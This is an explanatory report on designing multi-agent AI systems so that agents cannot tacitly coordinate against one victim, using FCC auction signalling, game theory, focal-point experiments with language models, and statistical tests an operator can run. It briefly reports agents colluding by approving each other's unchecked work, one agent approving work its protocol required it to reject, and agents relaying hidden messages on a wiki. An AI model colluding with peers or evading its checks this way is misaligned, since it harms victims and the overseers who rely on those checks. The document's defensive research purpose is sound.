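# Preventing selective targeting among AI agents by design: anonymity, random matching and model diversity

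## What selective targeting is and what it depends on

Selective targeting occurs when several agents direct harm, exclusion or exploitation at the same agent or person while sparing others. An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that acts on someone's behalf over many steps. Such agents increasingly share markets, review panels and games, where several may settle on the same victim through tacit coordination, meaning that they match their choices without communicating to agree on them. The setting often makes this possible because the agents see the same names, keep meeting the same partners or read the same record of who did what. A designer who controls the setting can change those features.

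There is little direct evidence on selective targeting, because most experiments with language models study price collusion or voting, not the choice of a victim. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, divide the literature on collusion among AI systems into two forms: pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and language models that hide messages to one another in ordinary text. When sellers keep prices high, every buyer loses a little and nobody is singled out. Such results are relevant to how agents coordinate, but much less to whom they would target. An episode among telephone companies in the 1990s is more instructive on that question.

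### The spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to auction radio licences in 1994. Its auction of August 1996 to January 1997 offered 1,479 licences, one for each of three frequency blocks (D, E and F) in each of 493 numbered local markets. Firms bid on all the licences at the same time, in rounds, until a round passed with no new bid on any licence. After each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, the amount and the time. It did this so that firms could learn from one another's bids, because nobody knew what the new mobile services would earn.

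Mercury PCS II and High Plains Wireless both wanted the F licence for Lubbock, Texas, market number 264. High Plains had also held the leading bid for neighbouring Amarillo, number 013, since round 68, and Mercury had never bid there. After a third firm stopped bidding for Lubbock, Mercury bid $1,375,013 for it in round 117, using Amarillo's number as the last three digits. High Plains kept bidding for Lubbock. In round 121 Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, ending in Lubbock's number, and High Plains had to bid $1,777,101 to regain the lead. Mercury then repeated these moves, and in round 127 it bid $2,326,013 for Lubbock. After that, High Plains did not bid for Lubbock again, nor did Mercury bid for Amarillo. The Department of Justice, in *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), reconstructed the exchange bid by bid and alleged that High Plains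 would have paid more for Lubbock if it had not given way.

The Department treated this as an agreement between two firms at the expense of the Treasury. But High Plains viewed the trailing numbers as a warning, according to the FCC's order on its complaint, and filed an emergency motion with the FCC while the auction was still running. In *Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997), the FCC found Mercury apparently liable for a $650,000 penalty. *Collusive Bidding*, by Cramton and Schwartz, reports that the FCC later dropped the penalty because bidders had not had sufficient notice of the rule. Mercury and two other bidders settled with the Department in 1998, without a trial or an admission, and accepted a ban on putting licence numbers into their bids.

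In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) examined all 23,157 bids and identified 37 bouts of retaliation. In 23 of them the retaliating firm used a market number as a code, and it won the licence it wanted 12 times. In the other 14 it used no code and won 7 times. In one uncoded bout, NorthCoast and NextWave both wanted Canton, Ohio. In round 161 NorthCoast stopped bidding for Canton and bid for Harrisburg, where NextWave had led unchallenged for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave had to bid more to take Harrisburg back, and NorthCoast got Canton. The near-equal success rates suggest that the codes were convenient but not necessary, although the counts are small and the search left out uncoded cases in which the rival gave way at once.

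The effect on prices is less clear. Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by population, and on the D and E blocks they paid $2.52 per resident covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the raw averages hardly differed. Yet prices were not unusually low in the markets that a firm won by signalling; the estimated direct loss was $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz infer that the threat of punishment was mostly effective where nobody had to carry it out. This is plausible, since a firm punishes a rival only after the rival has ignored the signal, but the six firms may also have found bargains for reasons that the regressions do not capture.

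The FCC first responded by replacing free typing with a menu of permitted increments, known as "click-box" bidding, so that a bid could no longer contain a market number. But bidders could still retaliate without one. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes an episode from 2006 in which Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been leading. T-Mobile immediately bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been leading. It was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and did not bid for Hawaii again.

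The FCC nearly hid the bidders' names in that auction. The Department of Justice supported the idea, arguing that publishing the leading bids without names would leave fewer opportunities for tacit collusion. But the FCC decided to hide the names only if competition looked weak. It would keep them public if the bidders' deposits together entitled them to bid on at least three times the spectrum on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. For its next large sale, the 700 MHz auction of 2008, the FCC (2007) adopted anonymous bidding regardless of the expected competition. Bidders could see the leading amount on each licence during the auction, but only the FCC knew who had bid until the auction closed. The practice has lasted, and Phillips Lytle (2026), a law firm, describes "limited information" rules as standard in its guide to the FCC's Auction 113, which ended in June 2026.

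Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions under different rules, counting retaliatory bids and other suspicious patterns, and found signs that the rule changes made tacit collusion harder. The licences and the industry changed over the same years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. Some bidders objected to anonymity. MetroPCS argued that small firms need to know who else is bidding, because their lenders take the presence of established rivals as a sign that a licence is worth the price.

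These auctions were not a full case of selective targeting, because Mercury acted alone against High Plains and it was the Treasury that lost revenue. In a full case, several bidders would have driven up High Plains's costs in market after market without doing the same to one another. The auctions are useful because bidders had all the means to do that, and the regulator removed those means one at a time.

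### Repeated games and the discount factor

Mercury's threat worked because there was always another round. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can base each move on the others' earlier moves. Idowu and colleagues summarise when collusion can hold in such a game: a small set of actors meets repeatedly, can observe one another and detect cheating, and has a credible way to punish it.

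A small example with invented payoffs shows the arithmetic. Four agents share a market. Three of them exploit the fourth and leave one another alone, which brings each of the three 3 units a round. Any of the three could also cheat an ally and take 5 units in that round. The other two would then turn on it, and it would earn 1 unit in every round afterwards. If the game lasted a single round, cheating would pay. Over many rounds the answer depends on the discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 that states how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Staying loyal is worth

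3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

and cheating is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Loyalty does at least as well as cheating when δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating once divided by the gap between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff. It falls with a harsher punishment and rises with a higher cheating payoff.

The discount factor δ reflects both patience and the chance that the same players will meet again. A designer can change that chance. Suppose that after each round the three allies have only a 40 per cent chance of facing one another again, and that strangers know nothing of what an agent did elsewhere. Even a perfectly patient agent then has an effective δ of 0.4, below the threshold, and the alliance against the fourth agent should break down. A known final round, which the spectrum auctions did not have, has a similar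 effect in theory. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone cheats then. Agents therefore have no future cooperation to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Bidders can sometimes keep prices low without punishing each other. Cramton and Schwartz discuss a model in which two bidders each want two identical items and the price rises from zero. Each bidder does better by taking one item for almost nothing than by competing for both, so both reduce their demand immediately and the seller gets nothing. The split is obvious in this model because the items are identical, but real licences differ, and many divisions would have suited the bidders. According to Cramton and Schwartz, this is why the bidders used signals.

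The invented market has the same gap. The arithmetic explains how three agents could maintain an alliance against a fourth, but it would work equally well with any of the four as the victim, so something else must determine which one is the target.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard answer, which is that people who must make the same choice and cannot talk look for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Random guesses would match one time in a hundred, but people do far better because they tend to say 1, 50 or 100. The payoffs don't favour those numbers, but each player expects the other to notice them.

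A victim can stand out in the same way. An agent at the top of a list, or the only one with a human name, may attract attacks unrelated to anything it did. For this to happen, the attackers need a common label, meaning a name, a position or a visible mark that identifies the same individual to all of them. In the auctions, the market numbers and published company names served as common labels.

Language models are good at this kind of matching. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 of them on questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and the models often coordinated at least as well as the people. They did worse where the obvious answer depended on local culture. Extra reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate rationale and then fell back on a rule such as taking the first option in the list, even though the experimenters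 had shuffled the order. The answers in these games harmed nobody, so the results show that models can converge on an answer, but not whether they would use that ability against someone.

### Three patterns that look alike

Suppose three trading agents all undercut the same small seller. This could have happened in at least three ways that look the same from the outside.

Each agent may have attacked because it expected the other two to do so, and because a joint attack would drive the seller out where a lone one would fail. This is tacit coordination, in which the agents try to choose the same target. Alternatively, each may have noticed that this seller had the least cash and would give in soonest. Each would then have attacked even on its own, and they chose the same target because they reacted independently to the same fact. Or all three may run the same language model, which tends to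 make the same choice when given similar instructions, regardless of whether anything about the seller makes it a good target and without considering the other agents.

These cases differ in what would change the outcome. An agent that aims to match the others' choice will switch targets if it comes to expect them to choose a different one. An agent that targets the weakest seller will switch when that seller's finances improve. Agents that choose the same target only because they share a model will spread out once they run on different models, unless those models have the same leanings.

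Aharon and colleagues compared how often language models and people agreed when told simply to pick an answer and when told to choose as if coordinating with an unseen partner. The models agreed with one another more than people did when told only to pick, so agreement can arise without any aim to match. Most of that lead disappeared under the instruction to coordinate, and people agreed clearly more than the models on the Nottingham questions. Agreement also rose when all the models came from one developer's model family. Convergence among language models is therefore weak evidence of strategy, and weaker than the same convergence among people.

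Bidders' intentions were hard to read in the auctions too. The Department of Justice conceded that a firm could suddenly bid in a rival's market for many reasons. It may have wanted the licence all along, spotted a bargain, or needed to stay active to keep its right to bid later. Mercury added the digits to rule out those explanations.

### The conditions and the measures

Targeting can depend on four conditions seen in the auctions and a fifth, similar decision rules, seen in the language-model experiments. For each condition, there is a measure that weakens or removes it. Some measures hide information. A pseudonym replaces an agent's name and can change over time or differ for each observer. Concealing model provenance means withholding which model an agent runs on and whose model it is. Random matching assigns partners by chance.

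| Condition | In the spectrum auctions | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A common label for the victim | Numbered markets and published company names | Hide identities, or give each observer different pseudonyms and a different order |
| Recognition of allies | Every firm saw who had outbid it and who had held back | Hide identities and model provenance |
| Repeated meetings in which agents can punish deviation | 276 rounds with no fixed end | Random matching |
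| Memory of past conduct | The full bidding record, plus knowledge from earlier auctions | Limit what agents remember and share |
| Similar decision rules | Of little importance, since the digits spelled out the message | Mix different models |

Different patterns of targeting depend on different conditions. An alliance that rests on punishment needs recognition, repetition and memory together, so in principle a designer can break it by removing any one of them. Agents can converge on a focal victim with just a common label and a similar sense of what stands out. Strangers can do this in a single round, so random matching and short memories do not prevent it. Agents that all attack the weakest agent do not need a name for it, because its weakness identifies it under any pseudonym. The designer then has to hide the weakness or protect the weak agent directly.

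The measures also depend on one another. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, as a kind of signature, and in earlier auctions GTE had signed its bids with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad. If the FCC had hidden the bidders' names but let them type any amount, a firm could still have identified itself to its rivals in every round. Anonymity had a chance of working in 2008 partly because click-box bidding had already stopped firms from typing their own amounts.

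## Check whether agents are choosing the same target, and why

Before changing the system, the operator should measure the targeting and find out what sustains it, because removing a condition that the targeting doesn't depend on won't reduce it. The operator is the party that runs the system and can see identities and records hidden from the agents. Measuring again after a change shows whether the change worked. Both steps require a log of every choice that records which agent acted, which agent it chose, which agents it could have chosen, and the names and order it saw.

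### The coordination index

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, who ran the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, measured agreement with a coordination index. This is the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n agents choose, and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

C = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The first agent drawn chose option j with probability m_j/n. If it did, m_j − 1 of the remaining n − 1 agents made the same choice, so the second agent drawn matches the first with probability (m_j − 1)/(n − 1). The index is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all options. It is 0 when no two agents choose the same option and 1 when they all do.

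Suppose 12 agents each attack one of 8 sellers. Seven attack the same seller, two attack another, and the remaining three each attack a different one. The index is (7 × 6 + 2 × 1) / (12 × 11) = 44/132, or 0.33. If the agents chose at random, the index would average 1/8, or 0.125, and seven or more agents would attack the same seller in only about one round in 600. Aharon and colleagues also multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice always averages 1 and systems with different numbers of targets can be compared. The example then scores 2.67.

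The index only measures how concentrated the choices are within a round. If all 12 agents attack the same seller in each round but switch to a different one every time, the index is 1 in every round, the same as if they had attacked one seller throughout. Counting the attacks on each seller over the whole run distinguishes the two cases.

The index can also miss alliances. If nine agents form three teams of three and each attacks a random agent outside its own team, the index averages 0.104, slightly less than the 0.109 for nine agents who attack anyone but themselves at random. Yet teammates choose the same victim with probability 0.167, compared with 0.083 for agents from different teams. An operator that suspects an alliance should calculate the index separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups.

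### Permutation tests

The chance level of 1/8 assumes that every agent can attack every seller, which is often not the case. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a game called Exclusion, in which each agent votes to remove a peer and cannot vote for itself. This rule barely changes the chance level with nine agents, but with three it lowers it from 1/3 to 1/4. Differences in role can have a larger effect. If six of the 12 agents in the example could reach only the same two of the eight sellers, random choice would give an index of 0.21.

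A permutation test accounts for such restrictions by building the chance level from the data. The operator calculates the index, shuffles the data to break only the link being tested, and recalculates the index. After B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1). Del Giudice and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles per run to test for factions. They reassigned the model-family labels at random, kept the family sizes fixed, and compared how often agents adopted the votes of peers with the same label and of peers with different labels.

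To test whether agents converge on the same individuals, the operator can randomly swap the identities of the permitted targets, separately for each agent. To test whether agents match one another round by round, it can shuffle the order of each agent's rounds, which preserves how often the agent picks each target. The second test is not enough on its own, because if every agent always attacks the same seller, reordering the rounds changes nothing and the test misses the shared target. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a similar pair of shuffles, one to scramble agents' identities and one to scramble their timing, in a game where agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden total.

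Shuffling across a whole run can also create false alarms. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained agents in separate runs, so the agents never interacted. A standard shuffle test still found influence between them in practically every case, because all the agents explored less as training went on and the shuffle destroyed that shared trend. Shuffling only within blocks of training time cut the false alarm rate to about 5 per cent in two games, the rate the test is designed to allow, but the rate was still almost 10 per cent in a version with four learners. Agents that all start cautiously and later go after larger sellers could cause the same error.

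The operator must also avoid filtering the data by the property it wants to test. In mid-2026 thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether different agents edited the same page within a day of each other more often than expected by chance. The first analysis gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. But Murtuza's program had already dropped every pair of edits by the same agent, so the real data had the highest possible score before any shuffling began. After Murtuza corrected this and several other errors, the test showed the opposite, that agents mostly returned to pages they were already editing. The agents did coordinate, since about 32 per cent of edits contained the vocabulary of relayed messages, but the timing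 of edits to shared pages was a poor way to detect it.

### Changing one condition at a time

A high index does not reveal its cause. To find that, the operator changes one condition, holds the others fixed and measures again.

| Change | Result if the targeting depends on this condition | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the names among the targets | Attacks follow the name | Attacks stay with the same agent |
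| Give agents false model labels | Agents spare peers with their own announced label | Agents spare the same peers as before |
| Reseat partners | Attacks weaken among strangers | Attacks continue among strangers |
| Replace some of the models | Choices spread out | The new models choose the same victim |
| Wipe memory, starting from a saved history | Attacks stop when play resumes | Agents without memories choose the same victim again |

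When testing with false labels, the operator should spread each real model family over several of them. If every Qwen agent becomes "Gemma" and every Gemma agent "Qwen", the groups stay the same and the test cannot separate the label's effect from the model's. Such a spread is hard when the families differ in size. Del Giudice and colleagues found that factions mostly followed the announced label, but some of their groups had four, three and two agents per family. Giving every agent a false label while keeping those numbers forced all members of one real family to share a label, so in these groups the factions also seemed to follow the real models.

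Reseating gives an agent a partner that is unfamiliar and also lacks the old partner's memories. To separate these two effects, the operator can keep the same agents and give them new names, or keep the name and replace the agent with one that has no memories. Replacing models has a similar problem, since the new model may simply be less aggressive. The operator therefore needs to run each model on its own as well as in the mixture. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) did this with four language models in a pricing game.

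The cleanest comparison starts several versions of a run from the same saved point. Cahyono (2026) did this in *Sticky Collusion* with 45 pairs of agents that had begun to approve each other's unchecked work, and found that wiping both agents' memories ended the habit, while stopping the reward mostly did not. The method requires knowing how agents without a shared history behave. Cahyono dropped two trial markets because new agents showed no competitive behaviour there, which made it impossible to tell lasting collusion from inertia.

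A condition may still matter even if changing it alone has no effect. If agents can identify a victim by either its name or its place in the list, shuffling only the names or only the list may not change the index. When no single change lowers the index, the operator should try changes in pairs.

### Coordination or a common response to weakness

Suppose the seller with the least cash attracts most of the attacks. Bajari and Ye (2003) studied a similar problem in auctions, where honest rivals may bid alike because they have similar costs. They derived two conditions that competitive bids must satisfy. Once the analyst accounts for publicly observable costs, the firms' bids should be uncorrelated, and a firm's bid should not depend on who its competitors are.

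Both conditions also apply to the choice of a victim. The operator can predict each agent's target from what the agent could see, such as the sellers' cash and size, and check whether agents still agree more often than predicted. It can also check whether an agent chooses differently when its peers change but the sellers don't. But any remaining agreement may come from a feature the operator forgot to include, or from agents sharing a model. And if agents coordinate on the poorest seller, cash will explain all of their agreement and the log will show no sign of coordination.

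Moving the cash shortage to another seller also doesn't show whether the agents are coordinating. Weakness is both a good reason to attack and a focal point, so the attacks should follow it in either case. The two explanations differ in what the agents expect of one another, which the operator can vary through the instructions, as the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments did. The operator can tell each of the 12 agents that nobody else will attack, then have it choose a victim. If the index over these solitary choices is also 0.33, coordination is not needed to explain the pattern. This could well happen with language models, which often agreed in Aharon and colleagues' experiments without being told to match. If the solitary index is only 0.15, the agents are responding to one another.

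Another option is to tell each agent that the others have chosen a seller other than the poorest, and see whether it follows them or stays with the poorest one. This works best when the gain from attacking a weak seller does not depend on how many others attack it.

The explanation an agent gives when asked, or in its reasoning, may not describe what produced its choice. For this reason, Lee treated the agents' written plans as description and not as evidence of a mechanism. One of Cahyono's agents noted that it should still follow the protocol and then approved work that the protocol required it to reject. Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses to test. If an agent writes that it attacked a seller because the seller was short of cash, the operator can give that seller more cash and see whether the attacks stop.

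### How many runs are needed

A run is one complete game from a fresh start or a saved history. Rounds within a run share that run's history, so 20 runs of 50 rounds provide fewer than 1,000 independent observations. If any two rounds from the same run have a correlation of 0.2, the standard correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, giving the equivalent of about 93 independent observations. The simplest fix is to average the index over each run and count each run as one observation.

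To compare a system before and after a change, using separate runs, the operator needs about

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

runs of each version. Here s is the standard deviation of the index between runs and d is the fall to be detected. The two constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall at the 5 per cent significance level. Suppose that trial runs average 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a useful measure would halve the excess over chance, bringing the index down to about 0.23. Then d is 0.10, and N is 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, or 36 runs of each version. A fall of 0.05 would need 142. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* has the same pattern for the test scores of AI agents: its 2026 estimates are about 9 runs for a difference of two percentage points and 36 for one.

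Many experiments use far fewer runs. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents under pressure to survive, used five per setting and lists this as a limitation. With five runs of each version, the operator could reliably detect only a fall of about two standard deviations, which is 0.30 in the example. That is more than the distance from 0.33 to chance, so the test might miss the change even if the targeting stopped completely.

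Saved histories can reduce the number needed, because each history serves as its own comparison. The factor 15.7 becomes 7.85, and s becomes the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions of a history. If s is 0.12, detecting a fall of 0.10 takes 7.85 × 1.44 = 11.3, which rounds up to 12 histories, or about 14 with a correction for small samples. Replaying the same few histories many times is a poor substitute for collecting more. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which compared 27 independent attempts before and after a change, estimated that, under one assumption about the noise, unlimited repeats would lower the smallest detectable gain only from about 6.4 points to 5.9.

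The average index can also hide differences between runs. If all the agents attack one victim in a quarter of the runs and choose at random in the rest, the index averages 0.34, much as it would if every run showed moderate targeting. Lee found several clusters of outcomes in the pricing game and used statistical tests that do not assume a bell curve. Lee's profit-based index was also negative both when prices were below the competitive level and when they were so high that customers stopped buying. The operator should therefore plot the index for every run and report how many runs exceed a threshold fixed in advance. Detecting a fall in the share of such runs from 25 to 5 per cent takes about 50 runs of each version.

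## Remove the shared names and ordering that point to one target

If the operator shuffles the agents' names or list positions and attacks follow a name or position rather than the agent that had it, the agents are using a shared label to choose their target, and the operator can remove that label. How much this reduces selective targeting depends on what else the agents could use to pick out the same individual.

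### Coordination without a common language

Four players sit around a table with four identical objects and cannot talk. If all four choose the same object, each receives $12, and otherwise nobody receives anything. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, ask what a consultant could usefully tell one of these players. The consultant can call the objects A, B, C and D, but another player's consultant may give the letter A to a different object, so "choose A" is useless advice. The players can only choose at random. Each of the other three matches the first player's choice with probability 1/4, so all four coincide with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

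If one object has a different shape from the rest, all four players can choose it, even if none of them has seen that shape before. With two objects of each shape, the difference doesn't help unless the players all rank one shape above the other. Attackers trying to choose the same victim have the same problem if they have no shared label.

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players who face such a problem repeatedly and want the same outcome, but may have no common language for their options. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains that, without a common language, a player must treat alike any options it cannot tell apart, and players in indistinguishable positions must follow the same strategy. They can therefore only choose at random in the first round, but the result makes the options distinguishable, and the players can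 use it as a precedent.

With two options, the players choose at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average, and then stay with the option that worked. With three options, they need at most two rounds. Suppose two attackers each choose one of three sellers and can see afterwards whom the other attacked. If they chose the same seller, they attack it again. If they chose different sellers, both can identify the one that neither attacked, even without a shared name for it, and they attack it in the second round.

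Goyal and Janssen doubt that a precedent is generally enough for players to coordinate. After two players have matched on one of two options, they could both repeat it or both alternate between the two. Either plan works if they share it, but the history does not show which one the other player will follow. They therefore need a convention about how to use precedents before a precedent can help them. The three-option rule avoids this difficulty because no other strategy does as well. But people do not always find such rules. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports that people learned optimally when the experimenters limited both the mental effort and the information involved, but that complexity and irrelevant information could prevent this.

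Hiding names within a round is therefore not enough. If agents can connect last round's victim with one of this round's candidates, they can use that history instead of a name to single out a target.

### What the operator changes

The operator keeps a private table that links each real identity to the pseudonyms the agents see. It draws a separate set of pseudonyms for each observer, so the same seller may appear as K7 to one attacker and R2 to another. When an attacker chooses K7, the system looks up that attacker's set and applies the action to the right seller. This works even if some pseudonyms stand out, because a striking name that attracts three attackers will usually refer to a different seller for each of them.

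The operator also shuffles the list of candidates separately for each agent. If the program shuffled the list once per round and sent the result to everyone, the agents could all target "the first in the list" as easily as they could target a shared name. Every tool that returns several candidates must also use the agent's own names and order, since a single price table sorted by account number would restore the shared order.

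Between rounds, the operator draws new pseudonyms and new orders so agents cannot follow a candidate by its name. It also removes details that agents do not need but that could identify someone, such as a joining date, a picture or a distinctive style in a product description. If agents need to know a seller's balance, the operator can give a range, because an exact balance such as $10,413 identifies the seller in every view.

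Suppose three attackers each target the first of eight sellers on a list. If they share the list, they always pick the same seller. When each attacker sees independent names and ordering, the second and third each match the first with probability 1/8, so all three pick the same seller in one of every 64 rounds on average. In general, k attackers choosing among m sellers all pick the same one with probability (1/m)^(k−1). The probability that all three attack one particular seller is 1 in 512.

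The protection is weaker if two attackers are enough to do the damage. At least two of the three choose the same seller with probability 1 − (7/8 × 6/8) = 22/64, or about 34 per cent. Over 100 rounds, there is a 79 per cent chance that all three choose the same seller at least once, although the victim is random each time. If one joint attack can ruin a seller, once in 64 rounds may still be too often.

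Independent shuffles can still put the same seller first for several attackers by chance. An operator could avoid this by putting a different seller first for each attacker, so that attackers that all take the first name never pick the same seller. But agents that learned the scheme could work out which seller the others see first, which they can't do with independent shuffles.

### How language models choose from a list

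The example assumes agents that choose by position, and language models often do. Aharon and colleagues gave models 14 Amsterdam questions and 14 Nottingham questions, with instructions to pick, to guess a partner's choice, or to coordinate. The models answered each question 30 times in each of three shuffled orders. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, and the appendix adds smaller models, GPT 5.4 and two versions of Gemini.

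One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match a partner mostly chose Florida, while the models took the first option almost every time. The models' justifications often relied on the assumption that another language model would do the same, which works only if both are given the same list. If models always took the first of five options, the coordination index multiplied by five would be 5 with one shared list. It would be about 1.6 if equal numbers of answers came from three lists with different first options, and 1, the level of chance, if each answer had its own random order.

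Shuffling the order does not help when the name itself stands out. In another version of the question, Aharon and colleagues advised the models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They scored 4.96 when they only had to pick and 4.75 when they had to guess, but only 2.86 when they had to coordinate, which was about the same as people scored without the advice. Numbers can also stand out. Given a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime. Giving each observer a separate set of pseudonyms deals with both problems, because the odd name or the prime number then belongs to a different candidate for each observer.

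The appendix also gives scores for single model families, combining the answers of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models and, separately, those of two 72-billion-parameter Qwen models. A score of 1 again means chance.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
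| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When asked only to pick an answer, people agreed barely more often than chance, while models of one family agreed about twice as often as chance. The appendix is inconsistent about the Nottingham questions. Its text says people still did better than single-family groups at guessing and coordinating, but Llama scored higher than people on both. The study therefore does not settle whether single-family groups outdo people on these questions, but it does show that they agree more than mixed groups, because their answers vary less.

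Longer reasoning sometimes lowered the score. When given the list of years and told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B at its highest reasoning setting often chose 1978, when the local football club won the league, while people tended to choose 2000. A model that reasons longer can find more reasons for choosing, and two agents may then settle on different ones. But Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning setting only in the two GPT-oss models, so stronger models may behave differently.

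### Differences that remain visible

Pseudonyms cannot hide a difference that the agents need to see. *How to choose your victim* (Abbink and Doğan, 2019) tested such differences with human players in a "mobbing game". Each player in a group of four can nominate another player or nobody. If three players nominate the fourth, the fourth loses their payoff and the other three gain. The game lasts 20 rounds, and in the main version the players cannot talk.

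*Mobs rule in the economics laboratory* (2020), a summary of the experiments, reports results for 860 participants. With a medium gain for the attackers, the rate of successful mobbing was 45.0 per cent. It rose to 71.1 per cent when one player was visibly richer than the others, but was 48.6 per cent when one was visibly poorer, which was not significantly different from the original rate. The player who stood out became the victim about equally often in both cases, so being poorer influenced whom the group attacked without making attacks more common. Having a different colour had a similar effect on the choice of victim.

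Attackers may accept a smaller gain to attack a victim they can all identify. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two AI agents each choose one of ten levers and earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. If the agents have no common labels and choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If they both choose the tenth, they earn 0.9 every time. The paper's training method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable options for each agent, and agents trained this way learn to choose the tenth lever. In a market, hiding names could similarly move attacks from a rich seller with a memorable name to a poorer one with an unusual product. After hiding names, the operator should therefore check who the victims are as well as how concentrated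 the attacks are.

When two candidates stand out, such as the visibly richest and poorest sellers, attackers can identify either without a name but may disagree about which to attack. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that share a learning algorithm but no labels. It showed that other-play can fail when several solutions are equally good, and that a shared tie-breaking rule restores coordination. Copies of one language model may well share such a rule, and relabelling the candidates would not remove it.

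The operator can show real differences between agents less precisely, for example by giving each seller's cash as a range. Suppose three attackers each pick a seller at random from the lowest range. If that range contains one seller, they all pick that seller. With two sellers, the probability that they all pick the same one is 1/4, and with four it is 1/16. Wider ranges protect the poorest seller better but give honest trading partners less information about whom they are dealing with.

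### The first attack and the public record

An attack can itself mark the victim. In the mobbing game, once two players had nominated the same person, the third usually joined them in the next round. Groups that kept a victim for at least three rounds took an average of 3.5 rounds to find one when the gain was high and 6.3 when it was low. Players hardly ever took turns as the victim, though the group could still have collected the gain that way. In 13 of the 17 groups with a high gain, the same person was the victim in at least half the rounds. These players seem to have had the convention that Goyal and Janssen thought necessary, which was to repeat what had worked.

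A later experiment gives some support to shuffling. *Breaking Bad* (Seidel, 2025) reports a version of the game, run with Dmitri Bershadskyy, in which a successful mob raised each attacker's pay from 24 to 32 cents a round, as in the original game with a medium gain. In the original, each player had a separate list order, and Bershadskyy and Seidel also reshuffled every list in every round. None of their ten groups in the basic version kept the same victim for three rounds in a row, although players in the median group nominated someone 75 per cent of the time.

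Bershadskyy and Seidel name the reshuffled order as one possible reason, but players still shared a set of labels, since each kept the same letter throughout and everyone saw how many votes each letter had received after every round. The experiment also ran online, paid slightly less in total, and had no fixed-order group for comparison. Mobbing returned despite the reshuffling when the reward for attacking the same victim grew from round to round. When players could also discuss the game beforehand, the median group had a lasting victim in 43 per cent of rounds.

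Even if an operator withholds the vote counts and the list of attacks, agents may still see the effects of an attack. A seller that has just lost half its stock stands out under any pseudonym. Agents may also be able to choose the same target before any attack if they can see what the others are looking at. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses shared attention as a signal for agents whose options are otherwise identical. A counter showing how many agents are viewing each seller could provide a similar signal.

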